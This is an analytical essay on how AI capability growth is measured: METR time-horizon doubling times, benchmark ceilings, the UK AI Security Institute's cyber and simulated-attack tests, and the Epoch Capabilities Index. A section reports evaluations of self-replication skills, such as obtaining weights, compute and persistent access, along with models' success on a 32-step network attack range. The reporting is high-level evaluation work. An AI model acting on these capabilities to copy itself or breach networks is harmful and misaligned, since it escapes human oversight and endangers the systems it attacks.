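METR could easily calculate a 99% horizon from its formula, but the result would be almost meaningless. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds if β is 0.6 and 2.5 seconds if β is 0.4. Barry's comparison of curves suggests that METR can't measure β precisely enough for any single model to tell these two values apart.

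Actually measuring a 99% horizon would require far more data. Kwa estimates about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of the 300, and if the tasks were too similar, they might miss the kind of problem that causes failures in real use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time how long people take.

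These are good reasons for not publishing a number, but Marcus is still right that the data do not show how reliable the models are at that level. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If models improved at long tasks but still made a careless mistake in one of every fifty short tasks, their 50% horizons would keep growing, but they would not reach 99% reliability at any task length.

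## Fitting a trend as models outgrow the tasks

The doubling time is the number most people take from METR's chart. For two models, it can be worked out from their time horizons and release dates. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later. In the table that METR published in January 2026, their 50% horizons are 60 and 320 minutes. The number of doublings between them is

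$$\log_2\left(\frac{320}{60}\right) \approx 2.42$$

and 273 / 2.42 gives one doubling about every 113 days.

Lee notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 managed tasks that took them about three hours, 5,400 times as long. Task length therefore doubled 12.4 times in the 78 months between February 2019 and August 2025, or once every 6.3 months.

Two models are a weak basis for a trend, though. METR's table lists horizons on both the original suite and version 1.1 for these seven models:

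| Model | Release | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's release divides the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 into two periods. On version 1.1, the doubling time is 2.9 months before GPT-5 and 6.2 months after it, which looks like a sharp slowdown. On the original suite, the same three models give doubling times of 4.1 months and then 3.4, a mild acceleration. Over the whole nine months, the doubling times on the two suites are nearly the same, at 113 and 115 days.

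### A line through the record-holders

Using more models makes the result depend less on any one of them. Exponential growth is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, so the usual method is to fit

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

where *h* is the time horizon and *d* the release date. Least squares chooses the *a* and *b* that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/*b*.

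A line fitted to the version 1.1 horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 120 days. On average, the points lie a little under a quarter of a doubling from the line. Based on that scatter alone, the range within one standard error is 101 to 149 days. The true uncertainty is larger because the horizons are also uncertain.

Claude Opus 4 is missing from that fit because it came out a month after o3 and had a shorter horizon. METR's trend uses only models that set a record when they appeared, which were 17 of the 33 on the original suite and 11 of the 14 on version 1.1. This rule makes sense if the goal is to track what the best available model can do. A developer that releases ten small, cheap models has not slowed the frontier, but including them would pull down the recent end of the line. In this case the rule hardly matters, since adding Opus 4 changes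 the result from 120 to 118 days.

The rule has two drawbacks. First, it favors overestimates. If two equally capable models come out together and random error puts one measurement 20% too high and the other 20% too low, only the first counts as a record. The line therefore tends to run slightly above the true frontier, and the bias grows as measurements become noisier. Second, the rule adds no points while the record stands. If no model beat the record for a year, the fitted doubling time would not change until the next record.

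### Where the trend starts

METR's table from January 2026 gives these doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals for some:

| Models released since | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Trends fitted from a later starting year show faster growth on both suites. On version 1.1, horizons grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 per year, depending on the starting year. If growth continued at these rates from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the best model would reach a working month of 167 hours in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, respectively.

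Any choice of starting year involves a trade-off. A long period averages out more random error but may mix eras that had different rates, while a short one tracks the current rate but includes fewer models. Analysts may also be tempted to start in the year when the line seems to bend, which makes any bend look sharper than it is.

A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up based on only six data points. The post treats the January 2026 update as confirmation and estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Its author attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale quickly while it used little of their computing power. The author expected this training to take up a sizable share in 2026 or 2027, and doubling times to return to seven months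 as a result. Even then, two years at the faster rate would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. A commenter thought the 80% horizons had already returned to the earlier slope after o3.

A doubling time means little without a start date, because the start date changes the result so much. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's headline figure for that plot was about seven months. Four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. The two figures therefore describe different periods and different tasks, and a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed since the original study.

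### What version 1.1 did to the trend

For models since 2023, moving to version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days. The trend line became steeper because the new suite lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for later ones, as the table of models shows.

METR switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time as it changed the tasks, so it ran some models in both programs to separate the two effects. On the original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, while Opus 4.5 had 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. For the same tasks and models, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 is therefore 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference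 to the three models METR tried, so the move to Inspect probably explains little of the change in trend.

METR notes that 131 days lies within the original suite's confidence interval, although that interval starts at 129. METR also explains that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas version 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170. Two suites that share so many tasks should agree more closely than two unrelated ones. METR concludes that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

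### Joining two suites

The figure of 196 days since 2019 appears in both columns of METR's table because it comes from one line fitted to the old and new horizons together. METR had only the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined them with the new horizons of later models. METR calls this a "stitched" trend, and it is valid only if one-hour tasks are equally hard in both suites.

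Models tested on both suites show whether a single adjustment can reconcile the results. If every horizon were 20% longer on the new suite, for example, METR could reduce all the new values accordingly and continue the old trend line. For the seven models above, however, the ratio of new to old horizon ranges from 0.42 for the later GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. It is below 1 for the two oldest models and above 1 for all the others, so a single adjustment would not remove the difference in trend. The geometric mean of the ratios is close to 1 (0.96) because the low and high values offset each other. To detect such a pattern, METR needs to test models of very different ability on both suites. Testing only the most recent few would not have revealed it.

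Joining suites gets harder when they have few tasks in common. A new suite for stronger models consists largely of longer tasks, which older models nearly always fail. For example, if a model has a horizon of 3.5 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, it would pass a 100-hour task about 5% of the time. Twenty such tasks would yield one success on average, and the model's position on the new scale would depend on whether it passed none, one or two. Much stronger models have the opposite problem on the old suite, where they pass nearly everything. Only models in between give useful results on both suites, and there may be just a handful of them.

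With few shared tasks, it is also hard to tell whether a model's horizon changed because the new tasks are harder or because their human completion times are wrong. Time estimates for 100-hour tasks may be consistently too high or too low, and nobody can check them against shared tasks if the old suite stops at 30 hours. Such an error distorts the trend. If the new suite overstates horizons by 50%, a true doubling time of four months looks like about 3.4 months in the year of the switch.

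### The ceiling

METR needed longer tasks soon after releasing version 1.1. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

An ordinary benchmark has an obvious ceiling. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise. A time horizon has no maximum score, but its confidence interval widens as models reach the longest tasks, because no task in the suite is hard enough to set an upper limit on the estimate.

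The precision disappears quickly. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 30 hours, close to the longest in version 1.1, and a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as before. A model with an 8-hour horizon would pass 2.4 of the ten on average, one with a 16-hour horizon 3.7, and one with a 32-hour horizon 5.1. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds only 1.3 or 1.4 passes. If the horizon doubles every four months, one lucky success would look like nearly three months of progress.

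Joel Becker of METR described the same sensitivity in an interview with Lee. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 in the March correction. Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours.

Opus 4.6 seemed to show a sharp acceleration in the trend. Its estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. However, Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5 hours, which is below GPT-5.2's estimate, to 66 hours, about eleven times that estimate. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

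On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This result is hard to include in a fitted trend. If METR treated it as exactly 16 hours, growth since Opus 4.6 would be 0.4 doublings in roughly two months, or one doubling every five months. If the true horizon were 24 hours, horizons would have doubled in those two months. Leaving Mythos out would avoid guessing its horizon, but would remove the most informative data point on the current growth rate.

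The room for improvement that Marcus saw at 80% success would not have lasted long. Naam gives Mythos an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, two doublings below the 16-hour limit. At four months per doubling, switching to the 80% horizon would have given METR about eight months before models reached that limit, and METR would still have lacked long tasks.

Tests outside METR have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a different suite of 37 benchmarks to test what models can do without writing out a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. According to the post, the S-shaped curve used to estimate the time horizon becomes less appropriate as models reach the ceiling on more benchmarks.

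One possible way around a ceiling is to infer the horizon from another measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, applied the idea to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. An estimate like this is a forecast of the result from a suite of longer tasks. The rule comes from models that METR could still measure, and it may not hold beyond them.

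### The suite of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 introduced such a suite, TH2. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues write in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

According to Newsroom America, the human times for TH2's longer tasks are estimates. Lee explained in April why timing people on such tasks would be difficult. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. METR also averages over several successful attempts, and only about half of its earlier attempts succeeded. Three successes would therefore take about six attempts, or nearly $50,000 for one task if everybody worked the full 160 hours.

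A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth per year. This is slower than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024 and faster than the 131 days for models since 2023. Neither difference should be read as a change in the pace of AI. The gap between 89 and 110 days is 24%, and the January revision alone changed the doubling time by about 20%, even though it kept most of the tasks. The new figure does suggest that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continued after models reached the limit of version 1.1. It would be hard to reconcile with a return to seven-month doublings during 2026, which the LessWrong post had considered the most likely outcome.

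Like the earlier figures, this one applies to tasks with a clear standard of success. Models did much worse on the tests of judgement in the same update.

### Which curve to fit

A doubling time assumes exponential growth, but other curves are possible. In linear growth, horizons gain the same number of minutes each year. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A hyperbolic curve is an extreme case that reaches infinity on a definite date. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then levels off.

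METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve in its original paper, which covered models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR rejects the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. With data from only the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth will stop.

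The critic Moss argued in February 2026 that the data are not enough to distinguish between growth curves. Whether this is right depends on the curves being compared. Linear growth is implausible when horizons have gone from seconds to hours, but the other alternatives are much harder to exclude, as some simple cases show.

If horizons follow a logistic curve that levels off at 100 hours, then at 12 hours the curve is only 12% below the exponential it resembled at the start. If it levels off at 1,000 hours, the shortfall at 12 hours is about 1%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so neither shortfall would be visible. METR is right that there is no evidence of slowing, but at this stage there would be hardly any even if a limit were only a few doublings away.

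Superexponential growth is equally hard to detect early on. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, there have been 3.4 doublings instead of the 3 expected at a steady four-month rate, so the horizon is only about a third longer. After three years, there have been almost 22 doublings instead of 9, and the horizon is more than 7,000 times longer. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months, a sign that the formula no longer describes anything real. Two curves that fit the measurements about equally well can therefore give very different forecasts.

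METR's comparison of curves also stopped in March 2025. The doubling times METR published ten months later, of 196, 131 and 89 days, don't look like a single exponential. They could reflect a superexponential curve or a one-time change to a faster exponential in 2024. An exponential is still a reasonable summary of recent data because it has only two parameters, and METR's data are too sparse to estimate a third reliably. That justifies using it to describe the past two years or predict the next few months, but gives little support to projections several years ahead.

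*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection to calling AI progress exponential. It argues that such a claim requires a scale on which each added unit always represents the same improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection applies to the claim that the models' ability itself is growing exponentially, but not to the statement that horizons double every few months, since that concerns hours of human work.

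### How long it takes to detect an acceleration

A rough calculation indicates how much data it takes to detect a change of pace. Suppose six models a year set a record, at regular intervals, their horizons typically lie half a doubling from the trend, and there are two years of data from before the change. The table shows the ratio of the change in slope to its standard error. A ratio of about 2 is the usual minimum for calling a change statistically significant.

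| Change in doubling time | After 6 months (3 models) | After 1 year (6 models) | After 2 years (12 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 to 3.5 months | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| From 4 to 3 months | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

A halving of the doubling time becomes detectable within about a year. A change from four months to three takes well over a year to detect, by which time the horizon would be about twice as long as the old trend predicted. These assumptions are generous. Version 1.1 had only 11 record-setting models in almost three years. The calculation also assumes that the date of the change is known in advance. Someone who tries several dates and picks the most striking one needs a value higher than 2 to rule out chance. The calculation also treats the errors of different models as independent, although all the models faced the same tasks. If the suite's 10-hour tasks happen to be too easy, every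 model that reaches them will seem to show faster progress.

A sudden jump can also look like an acceleration. If a developer makes one unusually large improvement and then continues at the old rate, later models lie on a higher line with the same slope. With only one model after the jump, both explanations fit the data. Telling them apart takes several more models, and developers release those to the public slowly.

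METR's work inside Anthropic shows how much unreleased models can help in fitting a trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that growth on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to having included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, though he concedes that someone who saw only the public models could have made a case for it.

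dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and came to a more moderate view. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are earlier or later versions of public ones released on the same dates. They score less than two points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If so, they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

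All these versions include some acceleration, and 1.63 is well within METR's interval, so the disagreement is about how large the acceleration is. Outsiders can't settle it from the report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

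## The UK institute's cyber tests and Epoch's combined index

METR's trend could be specific to its own tasks, and one way to check is to compare it with trends measured with other tests. The UK AI Security Institute writes its own tasks, many of them in cybersecurity, and keeps the riskiest ones secret to prevent misuse. Epoch AI's index draws on dozens of existing benchmarks.

### Cyber tasks graded by experience

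The UK AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them:

| Level | Who could do the task |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years of professional experience |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years of experience, or a specialist in one part of the field |
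| Expert | Someone with at least ten years of experience and deep knowledge of several parts of the field |

The report's glossary defines the apprentice level as one to three years of experience, but its summary says less than one year.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, they succeeded 50% of the time on average. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

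Experience and working time measure different kinds of difficulty. An expert may need ten minutes for a task that an apprentice could not do in a month, because the apprentice has never come across the technique. This task would be short on METR's scale but hard on the institute's. But the institute's levels have no unit. Nobody can say whether the step from practitioner to expert is larger than the one from apprentice to practitioner, so researchers can't calculate a doubling time from them.

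The institute applied METR's method to experts' estimates of how long each cyber task would take a person. The 50% time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true figure may be shorter.

One reason it may be shorter is that the institute tested later versions of some older models but plotted them at the original models' release dates. If a model came out in March 2023 and the institute tested an improved version from that autumn, the early end of the line is too high and the slope is too shallow.

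Changes to the scaffold could bias the trend in the other direction. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. If the institute improved its scaffolds over the years and did not retest the older models, some of the measured progress would come from better scaffolds rather than better models.

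In 2026 the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Later models, including Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded both trends. The newer estimate is much closer to METR's recent figures, which is useful support for METR because the institute used different tasks in a narrower field. The support isn't fully independent, though, since the institute used METR's method and relied on experts' estimates where METR mostly timed people.

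How far Mythos exceeded the trend depends on which version the institute tested. The LessWrong post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes that the institute first tested an early version and later the final preview, which was a substantial improvement. Two versions with the same name can therefore give quite different points on the chart.

### How far a model gets in a simulated attack

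The institute uses cyber ranges to test whether an agent can link many actions into one operation, which a single task does not show, however hard it is. These ranges are simulated computer networks where the agent has to complete a long sequence of actions without help. The range in the institute's Trends Report contains nine flags, which are short pieces of text that the agent finds as it progresses. The report gives results for the first three, which the institute tested separately. Models increasingly found the easiest of these three flags but seldom found the other two.

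A newer range simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. The institute counts how many steps an agent completes, so an agent that gets halfway receives partial credit instead of the zero it would get on a pass-or-fail test. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute's researchers gave each model 10 million tokens per attempt. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a GPT-4o version from August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An early version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

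Some simple arithmetic shows why counting steps is informative. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success at every step and has to stop at its first failure:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

When reliability at each step improves from 90% to 95%, the average number of steps completed less than doubles, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises nearly sixfold. Someone who recorded only complete attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a sudden jump. The step count rises earlier and more smoothly, so it gives more warning.

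Real agents can retry a failed step, and the steps are not equally hard. The best run in the researchers' paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack. A step count can therefore make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The range also has no active defenders, so a complete run does not prove that a model could get through a well-guarded network.

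### Tests of self-replication

The institute also tests skills an agent would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Its benchmark, RepliBench, consists of 20 evaluations, and the Trends Report covers 11 of them. They fall into four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

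The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded over 60% of the time.

This does not mean that those models had a 60% chance of replicating. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside the test, and that current models are unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. An agent would have to complete several of the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

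An average hides this unevenness. A hypothetical agent that succeeds at the four stages 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time averages 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7%. For this risk, the success rate at the weakest stage probably matters more than the average. The tests also measure only what models can do when asked. The institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

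### One scale from many benchmarks

The institute's series, like METR's, depends on a fixed set of tasks that eventually become too easy for models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on any one set of tasks by placing many benchmarks on a single scale. At launch, it drew on nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* claims that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

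The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025). It is a form of item response theory in which whole benchmarks take the place of single questions:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *Cₘ* is the ability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *a_b* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the published scores, without using human completion times.

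An invented example with two benchmarks shows how this connects models from different years. Call an older, easier benchmark X and a newer, harder one Y, and suppose for now that both have a slope of 0.1. Only the model from 2024 took both:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | – |
| 2024 model | 88% | 12% |
| 2026 model | – | 50% |

On X, the 2023 model's score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and the 2024 model's score of 88% to log-odds of 2. Dividing the difference by the slope gives 2 / 0.1 = 20, so the 2024 model's ability is 20 points higher. On Y, the log-odds rise from −2 for the 2024 model to 0 for the 2026 model, which is another 20 points. If the 2023 model has an ability of 100, the 2024 model has 120 and the 2026 model has 140. The 2026 model is therefore 40 points ahead of the 2023 model, although the two have no benchmark in common. The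 formula also predicts their missing scores, which are 98% on X for the 2026 model and 2% on Y for the 2023 model.

The slopes are the weak point of this example. If Y's slope were 0.05, the same scores on Y would put the newest model 40 points ahead of the 2024 model instead of 20. Finding the right slope takes a second model that has been tested on both benchmarks. Suppose this model scores 95% on X and 27% on Y. Its log-odds are about 1 higher than the 2024 model's on both benchmarks, so the slopes are equal. If it scored 18% on Y instead, its log-odds lead there would be only about half its lead on X, and Y's slope would be half as steep. The more models take both benchmarks, the less chance affects these estimates. METR's change of suites is at a considerable disadvantage here, because only a handful of models give useful results on both suites.

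Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can keep comparing models after single benchmarks reach their ceiling, provided that people keep writing harder ones. Near a benchmark's ceiling, small differences in score become large differences in estimated ability. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 88% to 89% raises the estimate by about one point, but a rise from 98% to 99% raises it by about seven. On a 100-question benchmark, one lucky answer could account for those seven points.

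### What the index shows

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set it by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. These are four of the record-holders since then:

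| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps with those of both o1 and o3. It is 4.7 points wide, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. Like the time horizon, the index is better for showing a trend over a year or two than for deciding which of two rival models is ahead.

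A straight line on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Under the five-point rule of thumb that Naam cites, a gain of 14 points a year would double METR's 80% horizon every 4.3 months. That falls between METR's latest figure of 3.6 months and the UK institute's 4.7. Because the rule comes from METR's data, this is a check on whether the pace has continued, not a separate measurement of it.

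Only part of the index measures agency. Some of its benchmarks require an agent to use a computer or repair software over many steps, but others consist of questions in mathematics, science or general knowledge that a model answers in one go. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that a model is strong at one kind of work and weak at another. A developer that improved only its model's mathematics could raise the model's ECI without making it better at long tasks. The index still tracks time horizons well, because models that are good at one kind of work have so far tended to be good at the others. This could change if developers began to specialise.

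Including many benchmarks also doesn't make the index representative of real work. Infobae reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the index in its assessment of the company, and warned that this version may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

METR now has its own index, called MCI. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which includes an appendix on how they model MCI, covers public models' abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, a much narrower subject than the ECI's. An index is useful to an organisation whose tasks have become too long to time. If the models' successes and failures determine how hard a task is, the ranking of models does not depend on anyone's guess about whether the task would take a person 80 hours or 160. The drawback, which Nguyen and Fithian also identify in the ECI, is that the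 score is no longer in a unit that people already understand.

### Whether capability has a unit

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis objects to calling capability growth exponential because no scale in use has units that stand for equal amounts of capability. His objection applies to indexes as well as to time horizons.

His objection to the time horizon can be checked against METR's own estimates. He writes that if an hour of task length always represented the same amount of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. METR estimates about 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the step added 6.7 hours, more than the 5.3 hours gained up to then. Nobody believes that this one release mattered that much. If each doubling counts equally instead, the step was 1.2 doublings,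 less than a tenth of the roughly 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

Counting doublings gives the more sensible answer, but that doesn't make doublings a proper unit. Nguyen and Fithian showed that the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were much easier for models than later ones.

The ECI has the same weakness, even though it estimates ability directly. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 120, 126 and 140. The yearly gain has risen from 6 points to 14, which looks like a sharp acceleration. If we shrink every point above 126 to three sevenths of its size, the scores become 120, 126 and 132, and progress is steady. The order of the models is the same, and if the benchmark curves change shape to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as the old one, so the data can't show which scale is right.

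One reasonable defense of the index's scale is that it is the one on which a single simple curve fits all the benchmarks. Item response theory has long relied on this reasoning. But equal steps on the scale might not correspond to equal steps in anything people care about.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another measure in late 2026. It indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lewis had already objected to measures of this kind, comparing them to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but does not rise in step with it.

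OpenAI's own data support him. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's estimated time horizon grew roughly a hundredfold between the two models. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and most of OpenAI's progress in this period came from later stages.

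Perplexity is also hard to compare across developers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a sentence into ten tokens and gives each the probability 1/4, while another splits it into five and gives each the probability 1/16. Both assign the whole sentence a probability of about one in a million, so they predict it equally well, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Researchers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per letter instead of per token. It is harder to correct for developers using different test text.

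Lewis also doubts that agreement between measures proves much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and regards it as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October of that year. Lewis replies that the same distortion could have produced both, because researchers write new benchmarks with current models in mind and developers train for the skills that popular benchmarks reward. Both series could therefore speed up even if progress elsewhere did not.

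This is plausible, and the two estimates didn't agree very closely anyway, since they differ by six months in date and by more than a factor of two in size. The UK institute's cyber results are somewhat harder to explain this way because the institute doesn't publish its riskiest tasks, although developers could still train on similar ones.

Lewis is right that a claim such as "capability is growing twice as fast" depends on the choice of scale. This includes METR's finding about Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". But results stated in hours of human work are still useful. So are the order of the models and the time one group of models takes to catch up with another, because both are the same on any scale that ranks the models the same way.

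### How far open-weight models lag behind

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is one of the more useful results from comparing developers. It indicates how long an ability stays under its developer's control, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The UK institute estimated it by counting the months until an open-weight model first matched or beat each leading closed model's score.

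In late 2025, open models lagged the frontier by about four months on the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines results from benchmarks in mathematics, programming, languages and reasoning. On METR's time horizon, they lagged by about eight months. The institute suggests two explanations for the difference. Developers behind the frontier may train their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may be weaker at long tasks in particular. If the second explanation is right, open models lag further in agency than in general ability, and the four-month figure understates the lag in agency.

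The institute describes the eight months as an upper bound. One likely reason is that METR tests relatively few open models, so one that caught up earlier could have gone unmeasured. But the estimate could also be too low, because some closed models had not yet been matched when the institute made it. Suppose open models matched two closed models after four and six months, while a third was still ahead after nine. Averaging only the first two lags gives five months, which is too low because the third lag is at least nine.

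The trend in the lag is less certain than its size. The lag shrank for a year and a half until January 2025, but after that its direction depended on which test the institute used. Even a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in the length of tasks models can do. A model eight months behind the leader has half the leader's time horizon if horizons double every eight months, but only a quarter if they double every four.

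## What the scores say about real work

In March 2025, when METR published its first time horizons, models that could write programs could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) concluded that capabilities were clearly increasing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear how this related to real-world impact. METR hoped that measuring task length would help clarify this, because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

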